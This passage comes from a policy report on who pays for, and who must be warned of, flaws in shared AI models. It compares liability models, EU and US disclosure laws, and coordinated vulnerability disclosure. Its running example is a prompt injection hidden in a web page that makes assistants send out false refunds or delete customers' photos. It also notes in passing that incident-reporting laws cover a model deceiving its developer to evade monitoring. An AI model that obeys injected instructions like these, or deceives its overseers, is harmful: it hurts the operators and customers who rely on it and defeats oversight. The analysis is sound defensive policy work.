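0.08 × (the smaller of the vendor's assets and the total claims)

to the vendor. If the number of operators doubles to 200, the fix is worth $16 million a year to them but still only $1.6 million to the vendor. A shared flaw is therefore especially hard to deter through liability, because it can produce claims much larger than the vendor's assets.

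With more than $25 million in assets, the vendor would make the fix even though it could pay only about a quarter of what it owed in a shock. Shavell's possible remedies include minimum asset requirements, safety regulation and making another party with some control over the injurer share its liability. An asset requirement would also keep out small vendors, including some with safe models.

Catalini and colleagues want liability rules that make companies bear the cost of rare but very large losses from AI. But companies are least likely to have enough assets to cover losses of this size, so liability alone is unlikely to make them bear the cost.

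### Does liability change anything except the price?

These results assume that a vendor cannot charge more for a safer model. Shavell accepts that if customers know a product's risks perfectly, they will pay less for a dangerous one, which gives the seller the right incentive without liability. An operator would then pay for the risk either as losses or as a higher price.

Tsoy (2026) makes a similar argument for AI in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. The model has one provider and several firms that build on its AI. The provider first decides how much to invest in safety. The firms then bargain with it over fees, add their own safety investments and compete for customers. In the basic version, only the firms pay for accidents, but the provider still gains from safety because it can charge more for safer AI. In an appendix, Tsoy moves part of the firms' existing liability to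 the provider and finds that fees rise while everyone's investment and profit stay the same.

In the running example, suppose the vendor and each operator split the gains from their deal equally. If the vendor isn't liable, the fix saves each operator $80,000, so the vendor can raise its fee by $40,000. If the vendor is liable, the fix saves it $80,000 per operator, but each operator knows this and bargains the fee down by $40,000. Either way, the vendor gains $4 million from 100 operators and makes the fix. If it could keep only 20 per cent of the gains, it would get $1.6 million with or without liability and would not make the fix. Tsoy's provider can also invest too little because it gets only part of the benefit, and moving liability doesn't help.

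The vendor's gain from the fix depends heavily on whether operators can see how safe the model is before they agree on a fee. The table shows the vendor's gain if gains are split equally.

| | Vendor not liable | Vendor fully liable |
|---|---|---|
| Operators see the fix before they agree on a fee | $4 million | $4 million |
| Operators cannot see the fix, so the fee does not depend on it | $0 | $8 million |

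Tsoy assumes that the firms know how much the provider has invested. The second row seems to fit jailbreaks and prompt injection better, since even the vendor doesn't know how well its model will resist attacks that nobody has tried. Operators can learn something from independent tests, which would make their situation somewhat closer to the first row.

In the appendix, the provider and each firm bargain over the firm's safety investment as well as the fee. A liable vendor would then write the $5,000 safeguard into the contract. This works if the vendor can check that the safeguard stays in place, but an operator can change its assistant's permissions at any time. If the vendor can't check, moving liability to it makes the compensated operators careless, and total safety falls.

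In Tsoy's model, the provider always pays what it owes, and accident costs grow in proportion to use. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, and the model has no common shocks that could bankrupt the provider. The assumption of a single provider may matter less, because Tsoy argues that competition would lower the provider's fees without changing how much it invests.

When a vendor and operators bargain, they also ignore harm to anyone else. Suppose each $1 million theft from an operator also costs the operator's customers $500,000 that nobody repays, and that the fix costs $10 million instead of $2 million. The fix would save the vendor and operators $8 million and the customers $4 million, so it is worth making. But the vendor and operators would lose $2 million by making it, so they won't make it, however they divide the existing liability between them. They would if either had to compensate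 the customers and they could bargain freely over the fee.

Tsoy's result about fees therefore applies only when liability moves from one party to another. Making the provider liable for harm that nobody paid for before can either increase or reduce safety. The provider gains more from preventing accidents, but accidents that no investment can prevent make the business less profitable, which leaves less reason to invest. This second effect could be substantial for prompt injection if vendors can never fully remove it.

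Tsoy's main measure of welfare leaves out direct harm to consumers. An appendix includes this harm, but that doesn't always raise the best level of investment in safety. Safety lowers the firms' costs, so they sell more. If many of the remaining accidents are unavoidable, higher sales lead to more of them.

### Who should pay for patching?

August and Tunca (2011), in *Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?*, studied ordinary software, which users must patch themselves. Patching takes time and money, so some users don't do it, and their machines endanger everyone else on the network. August and Tunca compared liability for users' losses, liability for users' patching costs, and a government security standard. Which of these is best depends heavily on how often attackers strike before a patch exists (a *zero-day attack*).

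| | Zero-day attacks are rare | Zero-day attacks are common |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor pays for losses | Can improve security and welfare | Ineffective |
| Vendor pays for patching | Paying the full cost can be best of the patching policies | Paying part of the cost helps if patching is cheap |
| Government standard | Can be better than either form of liability | Less suitable than sharing cheap patching costs |

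The table covers the case where the vendor has time to invest in better security. In the short run, when the vendor can't change the software's security, making the vendor pay for losses does not improve welfare.

*A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies*, August's summary of the same line of research, is more negative about liability for losses. It advises governments against this policy for software whose users endanger each other, because welfare usually decreases even when the vendor invests more in security. The vendor limits what it might owe by pricing out some customers. For instance, it might add $20,000 to every operator's fee to cover the average claim. A small shop that gains $15,000 a year from the model and has almost nothing worth stealing would then stop using it.

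Operators of a hosted model have no patch to install, so one operator's delay doesn't endanger the rest, but they may have to retest their assistants after each change. Operators that run downloaded weights must install the new version themselves. A vendor could pay part of these costs, for example by giving a discount to operators that update promptly. August suggests a similar discount for ordinary software and notes that a vendor can verify whether customers have patched. Verification may be harder when customers run downloaded weights on their own machines.

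### Whose failure caused the loss?

A loss through an AI model often has several causes. When a prompt injection makes a bank's assistant send out refunds, the attacker wrote the text, the model followed it, and the bank allowed the assistant to move money. The loss required all three. Schneier argues in *Information Security and Externalities* that no single party should bear all the liability, whether that is the company that sold the flawed software, the author of the attack tool, the attacker or the owner of the network.

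The vendor and the operator each hold part of the evidence. The bank has records of its instructions and permissions, while the vendor knows how it trained the model and which attacks it had already seen. The vendor may have changed the model since the attack, so the bank may not be able to reproduce the failure in court.

Even with complete records, a court may be able to establish only the probability that a missing fix caused an operator's loss. For example, ten operators might lose money in an average year if the vendor skips the fix, but only two if the vendor makes it. There is then an 80 per cent chance that the missing fix caused any one of the ten losses. A court that asks only whether the missing fix more likely than not caused each loss would make the vendor pay all ten operators, including two whose losses the fix wouldn't have prevented.

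If the fix lowered the yearly chance of a loss only from 10 to 6 per cent, it would still prevent $4 million of losses for $2 million. But each victim could show only a 40 per cent chance that the missing fix caused its loss, so none would win, and the vendor would have no reason to make the fix. A court could solve this by awarding each victim 40 per cent of its loss. The vendor would then pay $4 million in an average year, which is the harm it caused. Partial fixes are common for language models, so this problem could arise often.

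Shavell suggests raising damages when injurers often escape liability. If operators could prove only one claim in five, the original fix would save the vendor $1.6 million instead of $8 million. Making the vendor pay five times the loss in each proven case would restore the $8 million saving. But after a common shock, 20 proven claims at $5 million each would again total $100 million, which a vendor with $20 million could not pay.

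### Three limits on a promise to pay

In *Three Ceilings*, Bauer (2026) combines the problems of proof and payment in one model of professionals, such as lawyers, auditors and software contractors, who use AI in their work. AI makes expert-looking documents easy to produce, so a client can no longer judge competence from the document alone. A promise to pay if the work fails could be a better sign of competence, because keeping it costs a less competent professional more.

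If a failed job costs the client *v*, and the client can prove a failure with probability *θ*, the promise must be at least *v*/*θ* to cover the client's loss on average. But it can't exceed *L*, the most the professional can pay. It also can't exceed *mv*, where *m* is the largest multiple of the loss that a court will enforce before rejecting the promise as a penalty. A credible promise is therefore possible only if

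*v*/*θ* ≤ the smaller of *L* and *mv*.

Proof becomes harder if the person who reviews the work relies on the same AI model as the person who did it. Bauer writes the chance of proof as

*θ* = *θ*₀(1 − *ξκ*).

Here *θ*₀ is the chance with an independent reviewer, *κ* is the share of failures that come from errors common to AI models, and *ξ* measures how far the reviewer and the professional depend on the same model. For a job worth $100,000, with *θ*₀ at 80 per cent and *κ* at 60 per cent, the promise has to be $125,000 with an independent reviewer, about $179,000 if *ξ* is one half, and $312,500 if *ξ* is 1. If courts enforce at most 1.5 times the loss, only the $125,000 promise is possible.

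Better records and forensic tools raise *θ*₀ but don't give the reviewer a different view of the errors it shares with the professional. Bauer therefore wants rules requiring the reviewer to use a different model. In this framework, courts limit what a professional can credibly promise to pay on small jobs, where the professional has enough money, and the professional's capital sets the limit on large ones. The limit changes at a job value of *L*/*m*, where *L* is the most the professional can pay and *m* is the multiple of the loss that courts will enforce. For a firm that can pay $3 million where courts enforce three times the loss, that value is $1 million.

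Bauer applies this to six kinds of work in the United States, Austria, England and Germany, giving 24 combinations. If insurers exclude generative AI from the professionals' cover, capital becomes the tighter limit in 11 combinations, up from 3. With *ξ* at 0.4, a credible promise is possible in 4 combinations, down from 12. Bauer assumes that firms could pay 15 per cent of their former insured limit from their own capital. At 25 per cent, a credible promise would still be possible in 10 combinations. Bauer also assumes that insurers apply the exclusions to every policy, and acknowledges that this gives an upper bound. This is a working paper by the founder of a compliance firm, and its main parameters are assumptions or rough estimates.

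The value of 60 per cent for *κ* is especially uncertain. It is the average agreement that Kim and colleagues found between models' wrong answers, and some of that agreement may be coincidence. Agreement on a multiple-choice test also doesn't measure how often a reviewer would miss a mistake in a legal memo.

For model vendors, the framework fits some claims better than others. If an attacker steals $1 million from the bank, the loss will appear in the bank's accounts, and Bauer accepts that shared models don't matter for such mechanical checks. The bank may still struggle to prove the cause if it asks an assistant built on the same model to examine the logs. The limit on payment may also be tighter than Bauer's formula suggests, because the formula compares a professional's capital with one job at a time. If an error in a shared model spoils 20 jobs at once, the same capital has to cover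 all 20 promises.

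## What do current laws require of vendors and operators?

Suppose a criminal publishes a web page with hidden instructions, and a flaw in one vendor's model makes any assistant built on it follow those instructions when it reads the page. A bank's assistant pays out $1 million in false refunds. A photo-storage service uses the same model to sort its customers' albums, and its assistant deletes thousands of family pictures. The bank, the photo service and its customers want to know whom they can sue. The other 98 operators that use the model mainly want to learn of the flaw before their assistants read the page.

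Current law helps the photo service's customers most, at least in Europe. It does little for the bank, and very few rules require anyone to warn the other 98.

### What can the bank recover?

The bank has to start with its contract. Business software contracts commonly cap what a vendor owes, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard business terms in 2025 both set the cap at the customer's fees for the previous 12 months. Both also included an *indemnity*, a promise to cover another party's losses, but only for claims that the service infringes somebody's intellectual property. This protects a customer sued by a novelist for copying, but not a bank that has paid out false refunds. Large customers can sometimes negotiate better terms.

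If the bank pays $60,000 a year for the model, this kind of cap lets it recover at most 6 per cent of its loss, and only if it shows that the vendor broke the contract. If all 100 operators paid the same fee and lost $1 million each, the vendor would owe at most $6 million of the $100 million, too little to justify the $2 million fix.

In the United States, the bank will find it hard to get around the contract by suing for negligence. Under the *economic loss rule*, a company that has lost only money, without injury to anyone or damage to other property, usually can't recover it through a negligence claim. In *East River Steamship* (1986), a case about faulty ship turbines, the US Supreme Court reasoned that businesses can bargain over such losses in advance. California's highest court applied a similar rule in 2019 to shops that lost customers when a gas leak drove residents from their neighbourhood.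 The court saw no workable way to decide which of the many people who lose money from such an event should be able to recover it. Courts would face the same difficulty if a failure in a shared AI model caused losses at many companies at once.

The rule has exceptions that vary by state. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers, and Delta Air Lines sued for losses of about $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers had argued that its contract capped its liability at less than $10 million. In May 2025, a Georgia judge still let Delta pursue a claim of gross negligence, meaning carelessness much worse than an ordinary mistake. The judge did not decide whether Delta should win. A vendor that ignored repeated warnings about a flaw might face such a claim, but one whose attempted fix only partly worked probably wouldn't.

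*Mobley v. Workday* is a different test of a vendor's responsibility. Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's hiring software discriminated against him when he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used it. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025, she provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective claim of age discrimination. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

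The case against Workday shows how people rejected by many different employers might bring one claim against the vendor whose software those employers used. But the claim depends on discrimination law, which protects job applicants, and on the employers having delegated part of their hiring to Workday. No comparable law gives the bank a claim for stolen money.

The bank's position in Europe is not much better. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove in claims about AI, including claims by businesses, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. So the bank has to rely on its contract and on each country's ordinary rules about fault.

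### Who can claim under the EU's new product law?

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products whether or not they were careless. Software counts as a product, even if customers use it only over the internet, and the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. A model that another company builds into its product should count as a *component*, since the definition of that term includes intangible items.

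Only natural persons, not companies, have a right to compensation, and only for certain kinds of harm. The table shows how these limits apply to losses that one flaw might cause.

| Loss | Claim under the directive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The bank pays false refunds | No | The bank is a company |
| Money disappears from a customer's account | No | The customer has lost only money |
| A customer's private photographs disappear | Yes | The directive covers destroyed private data |
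| A self-employed designer's work files disappear | No | It excludes data used for work |
| A customer's records leak | No | Privacy breaches fall under other laws |
| A heating controller built on the model injures its owner | Yes | It covers personal injury |

The rules treat property and data differently when people use them both privately and for work. If the flaw ruins the designer's laptop, she can claim for it if she also uses it privately, but she can't claim for a file that she uses even partly for work. The photo service's customers can claim the cost of restoring their pictures, but a customer who can download a free backup has suffered no material loss.

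A business, or anyone else, that takes over an injured person's claim by law or under a contract can bring it in that person's place. An insurer that had paid a customer for an injury might therefore sue the vendor. This doesn't help the bank, because the $1 million was its own loss from the start.

### When does a vulnerable model count as defective?

Under the Product Liability Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public can rightly expect. A cybersecurity weakness can make a product defective. Courts must also consider how people will foreseeably use the product and what happens when it is connected to other products. A warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe, so a vendor can't escape liability just by listing prompt injection among its model's known limitations.

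One of the directive's recitals (explanatory notes that guide courts in reading a law) allows a court to find a product defective without examining it if it belongs to the same production series as a product already proven defective. If courts treated every copy of a model version as one series, the first successful claim would make all the others easier to prove. But the bank and the photo service have given the model different permissions and filters, so a court might accept that the model is the same and still want to examine each assistant.

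The vendor can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific knowledge available at the time, regardless of what the vendor itself knew. This defence looks unpromising for prompt injection, which is already well known. It might work for an entirely new kind of attack, although member states may keep or introduce rules that exclude it for some products.

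A manufacturer can normally also escape liability if the defect arose after it released the product. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software still under its control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. A vendor that can supply updates still has control, and a vendor that hosts its own model clearly can. If the photo service runs downloaded weights and ignores a safer version, the vendor has a stronger defence, because it could not install the new version itself.

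The directive doesn't require anyone to issue updates. According to the text in Prighter's *Recital 31*, that duty belongs in another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act. A vendor's release of a better version also doesn't by itself prove that the old one was defective.

These provisions suit ordinary bugs better than learned behaviour. They are written for products that an update would have made safe, but a vendor may only be able to offer retraining that stops some attacks. A court would have to decide how much resistance to attack the public can expect from a language model. It might conclude that an assistant with this weakness should never have had the power to delete albums.

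### Who pays when the vendor and the operator both contributed?

If the model and the photo service's product are both defective, the Product Liability Directive lets a customer claim full compensation for the lost photographs from either the vendor or the photo service. The attacker's part in the loss doesn't reduce the claim, but the customer's own carelessness can, for example if they failed to install an update that would have protected them.

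Customers will often sue the photo service because it is the company they know. The service can then try to recover the money from the vendor under national law. The vendor may argue that the defect lay in the service's design, which let an assistant that reads strangers' web pages delete pictures. If the vendor proves this, it is not liable for the defective product.

The vendor's liability cap might also limit what the other company can recover from it after compensating an injured customer. Neither a contract nor national law can limit what either company owes the customer. But the directive expressly lets a company that uses a component from a very small or small software maker waive its right to repayment from that maker by contract. One could infer that a company can't waive this right against a large vendor, but the directive otherwise leaves repayment between companies to national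 law, so the effect of an ordinary cap is uncertain.

An operator that substantially modifies a model outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it to others, counts as a manufacturer itself. Where no other safety rule defines "substantial", the change must alter the product's purpose, type or performance in a way the manufacturer didn't foresee, and also increase or change the danger. Some fine-tuning would meet this test. The operator can avoid liability if it proves that the harm came from a part it hadn't affected. A weakness inherited from the base model might qualify, but this could be hard to prove because fine-tuning can change all of a model's weights.

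The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a business. If the photo service had built its product on such a model, its customers could still sue it, but not the people who gave the model away. A flaw in a popular free model could therefore leave every commercial operator facing its customers' claims alone. Many downloadable models described as "open" probably don't qualify for this exception, because they come from companies and have restrictive licences.

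### How much must a claimant prove?

A claimant must prove the harm, the defect and the link between them, and most customers would fail if they had to explain how a language model works. Once the claimant has made a plausible case, the Product Liability Directive lets a court order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company does not disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.

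If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect, or its link to the harm, once the claimant shows that it is likely. The recitals give machine learning as an example of such complexity and state that the claimant should not have to explain an AI system's inner workings. The company can always try to rebut the presumption.

These rules don't fully deal with partial fixes. If an update would have stopped only 40 per cent of such attacks, its absence is probably not a "likely" cause of the loss, unless the court can tell which attacks the update would have stopped. The customer would do better to argue that the model was unsafe to begin with.

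### From what date does the directive apply?

The original text of Directive (EU) 2024/2853 applied to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and left products from before December 9 under the previous law, from 1985. A product released on December 9 seemed to fall under neither. In May 2026, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed the gap by changing "after December 9" to "after December 8".

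Model versions already on the market stay under the 1985 law, which left it unclear whether software was a product. A later update brings a model under the new rules only if it modifies the model substantially. For some time, courts may have to determine which model and version caused the harm, and whether that version was different enough from the previous one.

Each member state must also put the directive into national law by December 9. In June, Faegre Drinker (2026) found that the 27 countries were at markedly different stages and that Hungary had finished. The German parliament first debated its implementing bill in March, according to A&O Shearman's *Germany*. Claimants in different countries may therefore at first have different rights against the same vendor.

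### Which EU rules warn other operators?

A lawsuit comes too late to protect operators whose assistants haven't yet been attacked. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act does require vendors of general-purpose models to tell companies that build those models into their own AI systems what the models can and can't do, and to keep that documentation up to date. It must include the model's intended tasks, the formats it accepts and information about its training data. The Act doesn't list newly discovered vulnerabilities as a separate item, although a serious weakness could well count as a limitation that operators need to understand. Many free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation requirement.

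Vendors of the most capable models must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, and to national authorities where appropriate. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. Even if $1 million in false refunds is serious harm to property, as the bank might argue, the AI Act doesn't require the vendor to share the report with other operators.

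The AI Act has further rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that decide who gets a loan. Suppliers of these systems will have to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days, and organisations that use the systems will have to inform suppliers of such incidents. The EU has deferred these duties. They would not normally cover an assistant that only answers questions and refunds card fees.

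The Cyber Resilience Act comes closer to a general duty to warn. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers of software and connected devices have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, they have 24 hours from learning of the problem to send a first warning, and 72 hours to send a fuller account. For a vulnerability, they must then file a final report no later than 14 days after a fix is available. For a severe incident, they have a month. The reports go to a national cybersecurity team and the EU's cybersecurity agency.

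Article 14 of the act also requires the manufacturer to inform affected users, and in some cases all users, of the problem and anything they can do about it. If the manufacturer doesn't do this in time, the national team may warn users instead. Of the rules discussed here, this one comes closest to helping the other 98 operators.

Reporting duties last longer than the duty to repair. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the Commission's July 2026 guidance confirms that a manufacturer must report exploited vulnerabilities even after it stops supporting a product. It does not have to search its old products for them, but a customer's complaint or a news story can start the reporting deadline. The act's wider security requirements apply only from December 2027, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, so for more than a year a manufacturer may have to report a vulnerability before it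 has to meet those requirements.

The reporting duty has two large gaps for AI models. One is that a flaw must be under active attack, so if a friendly researcher finds it first, the vendor doesn't have to report it as an exploited vulnerability. The Fable 5 bypass and EchoLeak would probably have escaped reporting because nobody has confirmed an attack with either. The attack on LiteLLM in March 2026 came before the duty began. A similar attack today would look more like a reportable event, because severe incidents include those that introduce malicious code into a product. Even then, the duty would depend on whether the company responsible counts as a manufacturer.

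The other gap concerns hosted models. The act covers software products, but it covers the remote processing they need to work only if the product's manufacturer designed that processing or took responsibility for its design. If the vendor sells its own desktop assistant, the hosted model behind it seems to be included. If the bank's app calls another company's general-purpose model, the model probably isn't part of the bank's product. A service that the vendor offers only over the internet may not count as a product under the act, while weights that a vendor sells for download are more likely to count as one. Operators that run their own copies may therefore get the clearest warnings under the act, although a vendor can repair a hosted model much faster.

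Data protection law gives operators of hosted models a narrower right. Under Article 33 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a vendor that processes personal data for an operator must tell that operator about a breach without undue delay. The operator then normally has 72 hours to inform the data protection authority. If the flaw leaks the bank's customer records from the vendor's servers, the vendor must tell the bank, but it does not have to warn the airline, whose records are safe so far.

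### What must vendors report in the United States?

Three US states have passed laws on incidents involving the most powerful models. California was first, with *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025). New York passed the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate), and Illinois followed with SB 315, which its governor signed on July 6, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three as versions of one template. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

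The California and New York laws apply to developers of "frontier models", which took more than 10^26 calculations to train. These developers must report *critical safety incidents*, which the two laws define almost identically. Such incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury caused by the theft of a model's weights or by loss of control of a model. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

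Our flaw would almost certainly not count as "catastrophic". A catastrophic event must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to property, in a single incident. If all 100 operators lose $1 million each, the total is a tenth of that. With 1,000 operators, the losses would reach $1 billion but not exceed it, and a lawyer could argue that 1,000 separate thefts were not one incident. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be theft if a human had done it. None of the three cases described earlier (Fable 5, EchoLeak and LiteLLM) seems to come close.

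When an incident qualifies, SB 53 gives the developer 15 days from discovery to tell California's Office of Emergency Services. The RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to tell a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. In both states, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that Illinois also allows 72 hours from when the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred. Reports there go to both the state's emergency agency and its attorney general.

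Operators are not on any of these lists. California and New York exempt the reports from public records requests. California officials may share them with the governor, legislators, other state agencies and the federal government, though CalMatters (2025) notes that these copies may have trade secrets removed. The public gets an annual summary with names removed, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. The Illinois summary must also leave out anything that would compromise a developer's security, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. An operator could learn from these summaries that an incident had happened somewhere, perhaps a year earlier.

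Secrecy is sensible because a detailed public report could help attackers before a repair is ready. But the laws could protect that information and still require a private warning to operators. New York has some room to move in this direction, because its new office may consider further requirements for reporting or publishing information, including information about what happens after an incident.

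Operators can learn more from what vendors must publish before anything goes wrong. Under SB 53, a developer that releases a new or substantially modified frontier model must publish its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and explain how far outsiders took part in them. Illinois goes further and requires a yearly independent audit. The auditor must explain each way the developer departed from the law, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. A bank could use these documents to choose between vendors, but they concern catastrophes and will contain little about false refunds.

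The state laws also give operators no new right to sue. New York's act rules out private lawsuits based on its violation, and so does the Illinois law, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. In California, only the attorney general can seek the penalties, which reach $1 million per violation. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In both California and New York, these penalties apply only to developers above the $500 million revenue line, although smaller frontier developers must also report incidents. A state could therefore fine a vendor for failing to report without the vendor owing operators any compensation.

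The California and New York laws place their duties on the company that trained the model, so a bank doesn't have to report anything under them merely because it uses one. The bank may still send a report, since both states must let members of the public do so. Officials must review the developers' reports but may choose whether to read the bank's.

The table shows what each notice rule would do for an operator that has not yet suffered a loss.

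| Rule | Who must act | Who is told | Deadline | Do other operators receive the information? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, model documentation | Vendors of general-purpose models, with some open-source exceptions | Companies that build the model into AI systems | Kept up to date | Yes, but mainly general information about the model |
| AI Act, serious incidents with the most capable models | Vendors | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | No duty to tell them |
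| AI Act, incidents with high-risk systems (deferred) | Suppliers of the systems | National authorities | Normally 15 days | No general duty to tell them |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of covered products | A national cybersecurity team, the EU agency and affected users | 24 hours, then 72 hours; final report 14 days after a fix, or within a month for severe incidents | Affected users do, and sometimes all users; many hosted models may fall outside |
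| General Data Protection Regulation | Vendors that process an operator's personal data | The operator whose data was breached | Without undue delay | No, only the affected operator |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if life is in danger | No, only an anonymous yearly summary |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Frontier developers | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours to a suitable authority if life is in danger | No, only an anonymous yearly summary from 2028 |
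| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Frontier developers | The state emergency agency and attorney general | 72 hours | No, only a yearly summary |

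## Who should be told of a flaw, and when?

Few laws make a vendor warn operators about a flaw that nobody has exploited yet, so whoever finds the flaw usually decides who hears about it. The finder may be an outside researcher, an operator or the vendor itself. A warning lets people protect themselves, but it can also show attackers where to look, and nobody can take it back.

### What can a finder do?

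Suppose a researcher finds that hidden text on a web page can make assistants built on one vendor's model issue refunds. She has four choices.

| Choice | How it helps defenders | How it helps attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Tell only the vendor | The vendor can work on a repair in private | Operators keep risky permissions in the meantime, and the vendor may take its time |
| Tell operators privately as well | They can narrow permissions before a repair exists | Any recipient may leak the warning |
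| Publish | Every operator can learn of the flaw, and the vendor comes under pressure | They learn of it at the same moment |
| Say nothing | Attackers learn nothing from her | The flaw stays open to anyone else who finds it |

The usual practice is *coordinated disclosure*, in which the finder reports the flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishes it only after an agreed time. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026), written for people who maintain software in the PHP programming language, calls a private report "a head start". Maintainers can check whether the problem is real before deciding what to do.

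Warning operators before a repair exists gets riskier as their number grows. If each recipient has a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking the warning, the chance of at least one leak is about 5 per cent with 10 recipients, 39 per cent with 100 and 99 per cent with 1,000. The vendor of a popular model can't expect a detailed warning sent to all its operators to stay secret.

Keeping a flaw secret has its own risk, because the secret can leak even when the finder tells no one. *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Healey, 2016) describes how a group calling itself Shadow Brokers released 15 exploits that almost certainly belonged to the US National Security Agency. Several seem to have used flaws that were not publicly known, in security products from Cisco, Juniper and Fortinet that many American companies relied on. A bank that quietly protects itself against a flaw in its model leaves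 other operators as unprepared as those companies were, even though it isn't collecting exploits to use against anyone.

### Why does a deadline make vendors faster?

In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) studied how long a public body should keep a flaw secret while the vendor decides when to release a patch. According to Landolt and colleagues' summary, the best period is long enough for the vendor to write the patch but short enough to make it hurry. Without a deadline, the vendor tends to be slow because it pays for the whole repair but bears only part of its customers' losses.

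In an invented example, a repair that takes *τ* weeks costs the vendor $500,000/*τ*, so faster work costs more. While the flaw is secret, attackers who find it on their own cost the operators $50,000 a week in total. Once someone publishes it, the losses rise to $1 million a week until the vendor repairs the model. The vendor bears a tenth of all these losses through lost business.

If nobody publishes, the vendor chooses the time in weeks, *τ*, that minimises 500,000/*τ* + 5,000*τ*, which is 10 weeks. When everyone's losses are counted, the sum to minimise is 500,000/*τ* + 50,000*τ*, and the best time is about 3.2 weeks.

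| When the finder publishes | When the vendor finishes | Losses from attacks | Cost of the repair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 10 weeks | $500,000 | $50,000 | $550,000 |
| After 3 weeks, if the flaw is still open | 3 weeks | $150,000 | $167,000 | $317,000 |
| After 1 week, if the flaw is still open | 2.2 weeks | $1.29 million | $224,000 | $1.51 million |
| At once | 2.2 weeks | $2.24 million | $224,000 | $2.46 million |

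The vendor meets the three-week deadline because a fourth week would save it about $42,000 in repair costs but lose it $100,000 in business. It misses the one-week deadline because working that fast would cost too much, and the operators then face more than a week of public exposure.

A deadline also works only if the vendor has something to lose. If the vendor bore only 1 per cent of the losses, it would miss the three-week deadline by about four weeks, and the total would reach $4.3 million. Without a deadline, it would take nearly 32 weeks to fix the flaw, but the total would be only $1.6 million. So threatening to publish can do more harm than setting no deadline when the vendor's contracts cap its liability and its customers can't easily leave.

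In the software industry, the usual deadline became 90 days, sometimes with 30 more.

### When does a published fix hurt users?

A patch protects only those who install it, so the danger doesn't end when a vendor meets its deadline. Fershtman, Gandal and Choi start from this problem in *Network Security*. Announcing a flaw and releasing an update protects users who update, but it also helps attackers work out the flaw and use it against everyone else.

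Suppose 100 operators run downloaded weights. If the vendor stays quiet, each has a 10 per cent chance of losing $1 million because attackers find the flaw unaided, so the expected total loss is $10 million. If the vendor publishes a safer version, operators that install it are safe, but the chance rises to 60 per cent for the rest. The expected total loss is then $12 million if 80 operators install it (20 × 0.6 × $1 million) and $6 million if 90 do. Publishing lowers the expected total loss only if at least 84 operators update.

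The case for publishing is stronger when attackers can find flaws easily. If each operator already had a 50 per cent chance of a loss while the vendor stayed quiet, publishing would help once 17 of them updated. In *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, Canann (2019) reaches a similar conclusion from a game between vendors, users and a hacker. Disclosure can be the best policy in that game only when the hacker can search for unknown flaws with little effort.

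Users are slow to install updates. Landolt and colleagues allow nine weeks for installing a patch, based on an average for the software industry. Arora, Telang and Xu observe that most cyberattacks exploit known vulnerabilities. This is consistent with the worry about slow updates, but it doesn't show that publication caused the attacks, since some flaws become known only because criminals are already using them. The benefit of finding flaws is also hard to measure. A 2005 study by Eric Rescorla, which Landolt and colleagues cite, found no clear statistical evidence that finding and disclosing vulnerabilities makes software much better.

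### What is different about a model?

A repair to a hosted model reaches all 100 operators at once, so attackers can't target operators who are slow to update. Attackers also can't compare the old and new versions line by line, because both are on the vendor's servers. They can only send text and see how the responses have changed.

Operators who download a model must install any fix themselves, and the vendor may not know who they are. If the vendor also sells a hosted version of the same model, it could repair that version without telling anyone, but operators with downloaded copies would have no reason to suspect that theirs are unsafe. Attackers could test attacks on an old copy for as long as they liked.

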